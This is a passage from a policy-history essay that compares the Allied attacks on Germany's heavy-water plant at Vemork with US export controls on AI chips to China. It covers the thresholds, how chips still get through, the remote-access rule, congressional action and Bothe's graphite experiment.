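Most of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish repairing the plant from resuming production. By Grimnes's figures, new cells were in place by late April, but no heavy water came out until the end of July, probably because the cells had to fill with enriched water before they could deliver any at full strength. If so, the 500 kilograms destroyed partly overlap with the 500 kilograms that the plant would have made in five months, because some of that production went into refilling the cells. Germany therefore lost between half a ton and a ton of heavy water to the raid, compared with the four to five tons that a reactor needed.

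### The bombing of November 1943

Once production resumed, the British had to choose between another sabotage raid and an air attack. SOE thought the improved guard made a second raid too dangerous. The deputy chief of the air staff doubted that bombing would work, because the target was small, the hills ruled out a low approach and the cells were in a basement. According to Desplat, the British then informed the Americans, whose air force carried out the attack. Waltham says the initiative came from General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, who resented British control of special operations in Norway and wanted the plant bombed heavily. Both accounts could be true, since a British request would have suited Groves.

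On 16 November, 173 American bombers attacked Vemork and Rjukan. They killed 21 Norwegians and badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines that fed it. The high-concentration cells in the cellar were almost untouched, but two weeks later the SOE team reported that Vemork was "completely destroyed" and would hardly produce again during the war.

The prediction was nonetheless correct, because the Germans gave up making heavy water in Norway and decided to ship what remained to Germany. Reader and Clark (2013), in *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, credit the bombing with forcing them to stop. The damage to the cells cannot be the reason, because the Germans had repaired much worse damage to them that spring. Waltham thinks they mainly feared that further raids would endanger explosives production at Vemork, which relied on the same hydrogen and electricity. Heavy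 water was only a by-product, so they were willing to give it up to protect the main business.

The sabotage hit the heavy-water equipment and stopped production for five months. The bombing missed that equipment, but it ended production permanently because the Germans chose to give up heavy water there rather than risk further raids on the rest of the factory. The Allies had not planned on that decision, and the Germans might have continued if the factory's main product had been less valuable, so the outcome does not show that bombing is the better method in general.

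### The ferry

The remaining heavy water left Rjukan by train on 20 February 1944. The line ended at Lake Tinn, where the ferry *Hydro* carried railway wagons to the next stretch of track. Knut Haukelid, one of the February 1943 saboteurs, had stayed in Norway, and London ordered him to stop the shipment. He and two local men chose to attack the ferry because they could sink it in water too deep for the Germans to recover the cargo.

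The saboteurs knew that passengers would die, and asked London whether the result was worth the likely reprisals. London replied at once that destroying the heavy water was very important. A sympathiser at Norsk Hydro delayed the shipment until a Sunday to reduce the number of passengers. The night before, a watchman caught the saboteurs on board the ferry, but he believed their story that they wanted somewhere to sleep and left them alone. They planted a time bomb in the bottom of the hull. The bomb sank the ferry in 430 metres of water, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

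The cargo was about 15 tons of liquid but contained only about half a ton of heavy water, according to a surviving list of the barrels. The Germans had put so few guards on the train that officials in London wondered whether the barrels were dummies. Six decades later, divers working with PBS NOVA used a remotely operated vehicle to raise barrel 26. The list gave its contents as 1 per cent heavy water, and a laboratory in London measured 1.1 per cent, give or take 0.2. The shipment was therefore genuine, and the list appears accurate.

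Water containing 1 per cent heavy water could not run a reactor, but it was well worth shipping to Germany because the early stages of enrichment, which used most of the electricity, had already been done in Norway, where electricity was cheap. By the enrichment formula for a separation factor of six, making one litre at 10 per cent takes about 2,450 litres of ordinary water but only 16 litres of water already at 1 per cent. A plant in Germany could have finished the enrichment with less than a hundredth of the electricity needed to start from ordinary water.

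It is less clear how much heavy water the sinking destroyed. Grimnes writes that most of it went to the bottom. But the barrels with the strongest contents were only a little over half full, so some of them floated, and according to PBS NOVA these were probably the ones that later turned up in Berlin. If all 15 tons of liquid had been as weak as barrel 26, they would have contained only 150 kilograms of heavy water. The other 350 kilograms must have been in stronger barrels, including those most likely to float. So most of the heavy water may not have sunk, even though most of the liquid certainly did.

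Jomar Brun, who had run the plant, later calculated that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the Allied operations. Of the 2.5 tons it missed, the sabotage accounts for half a ton to a ton and the sinking of the ferry for half a ton at most. The largest share, the remaining one to two tons, was lost because the Germans decided not to keep Vemork running after November 1943.

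### What London knew

The planners in Britain knew the plant very well. Leif Tronstad, who had helped design it, escaped to England in the autumn of 1941 and helped plan every operation that followed. Employees smuggled photographs and sketches to London, according to Hydro's *1943 The Heroes of Telemark*. Einar Skinnarland, an SOE agent, had been reporting from the district since the spring of 1942. When Rønneberg met the advance party, he could draw the roads and buildings from memory while they gave him the latest positions of the guards. Tronstad had also told him where to find the key to the lavatory, in case he needed to lock up a watchman.

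Officials in London knew very little about the purpose of the heavy water. By May 1942, British intelligence had confirmed only that German nuclear research was continuing. The strongest evidence came from Vemork, where the Germans kept demanding more heavy water, and nobody could think of a use for so much of it except in nuclear research. This evidence did not show whether the research was aimed at a bomb. According to Grimnes, the Allies judged the danger largely by their own progress, reasoning that Germany might be working towards a bomb because they were. In fact, Germany had given up trying to build one by the autumn of 1942, before the first raid.

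Allied secrecy made the problem worse. Even Tronstad, who knew most about the target, had not been told that a heavy-water reactor could make plutonium, so he was poorly placed to judge how urgent it was to destroy the target.

From the spring of 1943, better reports arrived from Norwegian and German sources, and the British began to believe that the Germans did not expect a weapon in time for the war and gave the research low priority. The Allies still went on to bomb the plant and sink the ferry. According to Grimnes, they did not want to risk the reports being wrong or German physicists making a sudden advance. As late as November 1944, it was "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the urgency and purpose of the German work, according to an intelligence review.

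The stakes make this reasoning easy to defend. Another attack would waste some aircraft and some lives if the reassuring reports were right, but sparing the plant could help Germany get an atomic bomb if they were wrong. However, this argument justifies almost any attack for as long as some doubt remains, and doubt about a secret programme never quite goes away. All 35 Norwegian deaths in the bombing and the sinking came after the British had begun to worry less.

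Dave Wark, the physicist who tested barrel 26, calls the Allies' ignorance a critical intelligence failure, because German scientists had talked quite openly about their work. Better information might well have spared the ferry, which carried far too little heavy water for even one reactor, but it is less likely to have prevented the earlier attacks. When the British chose to act in 1942, the German army had only just stopped treating fission as relevant to the war, and the British would have found a report of that decision hard to trust.

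### Why force worked at Vemork

Grimnes describes the four operations as the first attempt at non-proliferation by military action, and Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives this some support. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, and names the glider raid as the first attempted strike on a nuclear plant. Grimnes's description fits the operations' effect better than their motive, because the Allies wanted to keep a bomb from a wartime enemy and had no general policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Norway itself later helped France's nuclear programme with heavy water. Goldschmidt finds the first sign of a non-proliferation policy in Roosevelt's decision of December 1942 to restrict the nuclear information that the United States shared with Britain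 and Canada.

Grimnes considers the February 1943 sabotage the model for any future operation of this kind, because it destroyed the equipment and killed nobody. It would be hard to copy. Rønneberg doubted that any other sabotage party in Europe had such good intelligence, and he still thought his men had been extremely lucky.

The Allies had much of that advantage because Norway was occupied. The Germans needed Norwegians to run the plant, and the people who had designed and run it wanted the Allies to win. Several of them risked their lives to help. An attacker can expect much less inside help against a programme that makes its input at home with its own loyal staff.

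The Allies also benefited from geography. Germany had no second plant to take over, so every interruption at Vemork directly cut its supply, and if one attack failed, the next could aim at the same target. The German army's weapons office had contributed to this by choosing cheap Norwegian production over a plant in Germany. The heavy water also had to travel hundreds of kilometres, including a lake crossing with the whole cargo on one boat, so the Allies had another chance to stop it even after the Germans abandoned the site.

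The war removed most of the remaining obstacles. Britain and the United States already had bombers, trained saboteurs and the support of the Norwegian government in exile, and because they were already at war, attacking Vemork did not risk starting one. They could also accept losses that would have been very hard to justify in peacetime. Grimnes's figures for the four operations total 80 deaths, excluding any American aircrew.

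None of this was available to France in March 1940. Norway was neutral, so Allier needed the owner's consent. He got it because a French bank controlled the company and Aubert sided with the Allies. The loan kept the entire stock out of German hands without loss of life. Aubert also promised to reserve the plant's future output for France, but that promise had no effect once German troops held Vemork.

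## What the chip controls forbid and how chips still get through

The American chip controls need companies in several countries to turn away good customers for years. Obeying costs these companies money each time, and some of them resent it. Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump to let Nvidia ship some chips directly to China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). France needed one owner's consent, on one day, to remove Norway's heavy water, and the saboteurs at Vemork did not need Norsk Hydro's agreement at all. The saboteurs also destroyed heavy water that Germany already had, whereas an export control leaves existing stocks alone.

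A control also has to be public, because companies cannot obey limits they have not seen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the controls, publishes the exact performance at which a chip needs a licence and usually the date the limit takes effect. This notice lets chip designers build products just below the limit and buyers order before the date, whereas the guards at Vemork had no warning of the February 1943 raid.

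### How an export control works

BIS's list of controlled goods includes any accelerator whose total processing performance (TPP) reaches a threshold. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

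A seller needs a licence to export a listed chip to certain destinations, but the listing itself does not ban the export. Whether the seller gets a licence depends heavily on how BIS reviews applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a presumption of denial, but weighs each on its merits under case-by-case review.

Other rules concern the buyer. BIS's Entity List names companies that cannot receive American goods without a licence. A buyer's intended use or a parent company in China can also trigger a licence requirement. BIS can also impose a requirement privately, through an "is informed" letter telling a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia says that BIS never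 sent it such a letter about Megaspeed, and that it stopped selling to the company voluntarily in June 2025.

TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. Washington claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses some of these. The authority continues after a chip is sold, so a Malaysian company may need an American licence to send a server to China or to pass it to another firm in Malaysia. BIS has applied the same reasoning to China's own products. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, recounts the bureau's May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators risked breaking US export law.

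This kind of authority is only as strong as the threat behind it. Losing access to American technology would be ruinous for TSMC but would matter much less to a trading company set up to make a few sales.

### Chips built to fit the rules

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its two best accelerators, the A100 and the H100. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link speed mattered because training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400, left the processing power unchanged, and sold China the new versions as the A800 and H800.

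The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area), so that makers could not escape the threshold by dividing a large chip into several small ones. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives 17 November as the effective date, but BIS told Nvidia in late October to stop shipping the affected chips immediately.

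Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 fell just below a secondary threshold of 2,400. It does arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but it has the H100's full link speed and faster memory. It is therefore poor value for training but quite good for running finished models, a task in which chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
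|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Free until August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

China could also try to build its own accelerators from imported parts. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, added about 140 companies to the Entity List and extended its authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes this rule as the first in a rapid series that continued through the last weeks of the Biden administration.

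One of those rules dealt with foundries. In October 2024 analysts had found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator. Huawei had been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020, but a different customer had placed the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted accelerator unless they could show otherwise, for example with an order from a designer on an approved list.

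### From worldwide licensing to H200 sales

A company in Malaysia or the Gulf could still buy accelerators in large numbers, and Washington had little control over what happened to them next. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It largely exempted 18 close allies and set limits for most other countries, typically 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which exporters had to comply with most of the rule.

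Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, though it had no replacement ready. Some exporters concluded that companies with Chinese parents could now buy freely as long as they operated outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, but did not say so until 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces the requirement for such companies to November 2023, well before the rescinded rule. BIS (2026) made the same point in its guidance and allowed legitimate data centres to keep using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips were shipped during that year.

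American policy on the H20 changed direction twice in four months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock. In July the government promised licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying, which did more to keep the chips out of China than the American licence requirement had. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

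In September 2025 BIS also tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries by extending the restrictions to any firm in which they held at least half the shares. Washington and Beijing reached a trade truce within weeks, and BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The rule of 15 January 2026 loosened the controls rather than closing a gap in them. This rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200 and chips of similar performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. A year before the rule, the US government had been trying to ration such chips to most of the world.

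The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires exporters to certify that American buyers have enough of the product and that making it for China will not take factory capacity from American orders. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

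At the same time, the US government imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips in the same performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import duty on chips that enter the country on their way to China. The tariff gives the government a financial interest in the sales it licenses, which makes the policy's aim less clear than that of the earlier rules.

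### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Throughout these changes, a Chinese company could legally rent an accelerator it could not buy. The chip stayed in a foreign data centre, and the customer sent in data and received results over the internet. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity in this way was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate the accelerator boom, and they left a large gap in controls meant to limit compute.

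The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips but not the rental of their computing power. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking who the centre's customers are.

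Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. OpenAI used 25,000 A100s, with a combined TPP of about 125 million, for GPT-4, a leading model several years ago. The limit is about a tenth of that. Small experiments remain legal. Data centres that pool their computing count as one, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

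Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A separate clause gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. But the same accelerators can recommend videos or train a language model, so enforcing the exemption depends on knowing what a customer is running, which is harder to check than a chip's location.

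The rule also requires licences for all advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule removes some of the ways a foundry could show that a chip from a designer in certain countries was not a restricted accelerator. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government decided not to enforce it.

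Some renting remains outside the rule. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Morrison Foerster also expect a dispute over whether earlier rentals were legal, because they call BIS's assertions on that question contestable.

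In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, takes this as proof that the Commerce Department resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Trump suggested a motive when he said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Unlike the attacks on Vemork, a peacetime control has to be weighed against the other things the government wants from the target country.

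### Chipmaking tools, the Netherlands and Japan

Controls on accelerators would not work for long if China could buy the machines to make them. The October 2022 rule therefore restricted exports of American tools to advanced chip factories in China and barred Americans from helping to run those factories. American companies make essential equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, but the lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and Japanese companies make substitutes for many American tools. If the United States had acted alone, its companies would have lost sales to foreign competitors.

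The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export. After months of negotiation with Washington, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September. A year later, the Netherlands extended the requirement to two older immersion models.

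The United States combined inducements with pressure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a worldwide American control on certain chipmaking tools, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The December 2024 rule similarly extended American authority to more foreign-made tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own restrictions. An ally that writes its own rules can decide what its companies sell, at least until the United States finds those rules too weak.

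The negotiations gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the first half of 2024, and those machines are now in Chinese factories. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory in China, and for years they had open-ended American permission to bring in equipment. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that annual licences have replaced that permission, so Washington can now reconsider it every year.

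### How many chips get through

Chips reach Chinese developers through early purchases, smuggling, rental and licensed sales, and only smuggling clearly breaks the rules.

The simplest way to get chips is to buy them before they are banned. In the summer of 2023, with new restrictions expected, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The October rule came before most of the second order could be delivered. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on H800s, which were legal to buy when Nvidia first sold them.

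Smuggling is much harder to measure. SemiAnalysis has the highest estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electric power have ended up in China. Each chip uses roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run between 750,000 and a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues offer trade statistics as public evidence. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Most of this gap can be explained without smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Many of those servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China.

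The prices are better evidence that advanced chips are reaching China. Only in 2026 did servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia reach an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 each. A server with eight advanced accelerators costs about that much, and ordinary servers cost far less. Importers have little need to disguise the goods when they arrive, because Chinese customs officers have no reason to enforce American law. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in these statistics at about $11 billion for 2026.

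At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 accelerators, which would need 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The public figures therefore support between a fifth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and perhaps less, since some of the servers may have had licences. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data, which the firm sells, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. The firm believes the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which would not appear in Taiwanese or Malaysian statistics.

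Other figures cover different things. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand accelerators into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, but only some of those chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline that credits Huang's ties with a former Megaspeed executive for more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved a smaller sum, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

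The table converts the dollar figures at $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server:

| Figure | What it covers | Approximate number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, $160 million | One criminal case | 3,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 |
| The Information, over $7 billion | Sales to China linked to one executive | At least 140,000 |
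| Nanos and colleagues, $11 billion | Servers visible in 2026 trade statistics | 220,000 |
| Johnson, $12 billion | Megaspeed's purchases, wherever the chips went | 240,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, 1.5 gigawatts | All restricted Nvidia chips in China | 750,000 to 1 million |

Adding these figures together would count some chips two or three times. They make it likely that smuggling amounts to hundreds of thousands of accelerators over several years, but a total of either 300,000 or a million would fit the public evidence. The proven cases are a tiny share of either total.

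Nvidia knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but its testimony has not narrowed the range. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that Huang used to say he was certain nobody was smuggling the company's chips to China. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to the former Megaspeed executive, and the board soon reinstated him. On 1 December, two House committees interviewed him for 11 hours in a closed session. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

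According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The transcript supports only the weaker claim that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, quotes those words but also writes that Huang admitted Nvidia itself had smuggled chips, which goes well beyond them.

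Huang could not tell the committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". His concession settles whether chips get past the controls, which few people outside Nvidia still disputed, but does not improve estimates of how many do.

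Chinese companies may get as much computing power from rented chips as from smuggled ones. Megaspeed and similar firms built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. That suggests a big market, but cloud contracts can run for years and their prices cover power, buildings and profit, so the figure can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

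The rule's early effects extend beyond the cloud companies. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. A published rule can have these effects within weeks, without an inspection or an arrest, because banks and large manufacturers have too much to lose by breaking it. It is less likely to deter smugglers, who have already accepted that risk.

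Licensed and unrestricted sales have been large too. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter of 2025, or 300,000 to 380,000 chips at $12,000 to $15,000 each. That is more than twice the middle estimate for chips smuggled in all of 2024, although the H20s' combined processing performance equalled that of only about 50,000 H100s. The H200's processing performance is not reduced in this way. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia may ship one H200 to China for every two it ships to American customers, so licensed sales could in principle exceed smuggling if BIS approves them and Beijing lets companies buy.

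### What Congress had pending

On 3 December 2026 Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) opens with rare agreement between the parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also blamed the government for allowing the evasion.

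The government's role is still unclear. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through it on the way to Malaysia. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. The letters would show which customers BIS had formally warned companies about, and when.

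The Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills then before Congress, would extend export controls to computing that foreigners use over the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, and it was still waiting for the Senate in early December. The November rule already covers much of the same activity, but BIS could withdraw that rule as easily as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas only Congress could repeal the act. The act would also give BIS clear authority over remote access, which would weaken legal challenges based on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

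ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the main proposals in the Senate. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to ensure they stay where their licences allow. Tracking could turn guesses about smuggling into something closer to a count, at least for new chips, but it would not show who is using a chip remotely. Another proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, which could have delayed the H200 sales.

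The MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking tools, would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt the same restrictions on Chinese chipmakers as the United States. Until now Washington has mostly exempted the Netherlands and Japan in return for controls that they wrote themselves. The act would take away much of that freedom, so their governments might resist it, and the policy cannot work without their cooperation.

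## Doing without the input: graphite in Germany, efficient training in China

Attacking Vemork could stop a German reactor only if the reactor needed heavy water, and the chip controls can slow Chinese AI only as far as Chinese developers need the chips. German physicists knew that graphite, or ordinary water with enriched uranium, could replace heavy water, but they managed to use neither. Chinese developers have found no replacement for accelerators, but they have found ways to do far more with each one.

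### Why boron spoils graphite

Graphite is a dense, crystalline form of carbon. Carbon nuclei rarely capture neutrons and are light enough to slow them, though less efficiently than deuterium. A neutron from fission needs roughly 115 collisions with carbon nuclei to slow down fully, compared with about 25 for deuterium, so a graphite reactor has to be much bigger than a heavy-water one. According to Waltham, the world's first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, contained 385 tons of graphite and 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. The Germans hoped to manage with four to five tons of heavy water.

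With so many collisions, even a trace of the wrong impurity matters. The chance that a nucleus will capture a passing neutron is proportional to its capture cross-section, an area measured in barns. In a graphite reactor, the cross-section is about 0.0032 barns for carbon and about 619 barns for boron. One boron atom therefore captures as many neutrons as nearly 200,000 carbon atoms, so five boron atoms per million are enough to double the losses.

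In April 1940 Karl-Heinz Höcker, a young theorist in the German project, calculated how much neutron capture a graphite reactor could tolerate. He found that the neutrons would stop multiplying at 7.8 millibarns per carbon atom. His calculation assumed endless layers of uranium and carbon, from which no neutrons could leak. A real reactor loses neutrons at its edges, so it would have needed graphite well below that limit.

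### Bothe's measurement

Many histories blame Germany's rejection of graphite on one faulty experiment. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested electrode graphite from Siemens, which they thought was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. They put a neutron source at the centre of a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, lowered the sphere into a tank of water and measured how the number of slow neutrons changed with distance from the centre. This gave them the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons travel before capture. The result was 36 centimetres, when they had expected 61.

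The capture cross-section follows from the diffusion length:

σ(capture) = 1 / (3 N² σ(scattering) L²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σ(scattering) describes how readily a nucleus deflects neutrons without capturing them. Bothe and Jensen's result was 9.2 millibarns, which was above Höcker's limit.

Bothe and Jensen then tested whether the carbon or its impurities caused the extra neutron capture. They burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities were the cause, the ash should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons that reached it, but it absorbed only 7 per cent. They concluded that carbon itself had a capture cross-section of about 7.5 millibarns and that even perfect purification would hardly help.

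The true figure for pure carbon is less than half that. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg blamed air trapped between Bothe's blocks, since the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. He said his colleagues had trusted the result. Waltham doesn't mention the air but gives a similar account, in which impurities made the early measurements too high, Europe rejected carbon, and the struggle for Norwegian heavy water followed.

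Patrick Park, Sebastian Herzele and Timothy Koeth re-examined the experiment in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, using a computer simulation of the sphere. They rule out the air gaps, because 1 per cent of air would have raised the capture to 17.7 millibarns. The more important error was in the scattering figure. Bothe used 4 barns, close to the value Heisenberg and Fermi used, but the correct figure is 4.93. With that correction, the Siemens graphite captures 7.7 millibarns.

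Other wartime measurements support this. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen and later Giessen, examined the light the graphite gave off in an electric arc and found about seven boron atoms per million, along with a trace of cadmium. Carbon itself contributes 3.2 millibarns, and the boron would add 4.3 and the cadmium about 0.2, which again gives a total of 7.7.

Bothe was therefore nearly right about the graphite but wrong about the cause of its absorption. His ash test missed the boron because some boron atoms sit inside the carbon crystals and escape as gas when the graphite burns, which scientists did not understand until the 1950s. Fermi burned American graphite in the same month and was equally puzzled to find less than half the expected absorption in its ash.

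The Siemens figure of 7.7 is too close to Höcker's limit of 7.8 to show that a reactor would have worked, because one number is a modern correction and the other is a 1940 estimate from poor data. A 1980 calculation by a former student of Bothe's, which Park and colleagues cite, is a better guide. It showed that a reactor made with Siemens graphite would have had to be impractically large, much larger than the one in Chicago.

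The army's records also count against the older account. In February 1942 the German army's weapons office reviewed the whole project and noted in its report that Bothe's graphite had contained some boron, and that pure carbon probably captured fewer neutrons than he had thought. The army rejected graphite anyway, so ignorance of the boron cannot have been the deciding factor.

### The supply of clean coke

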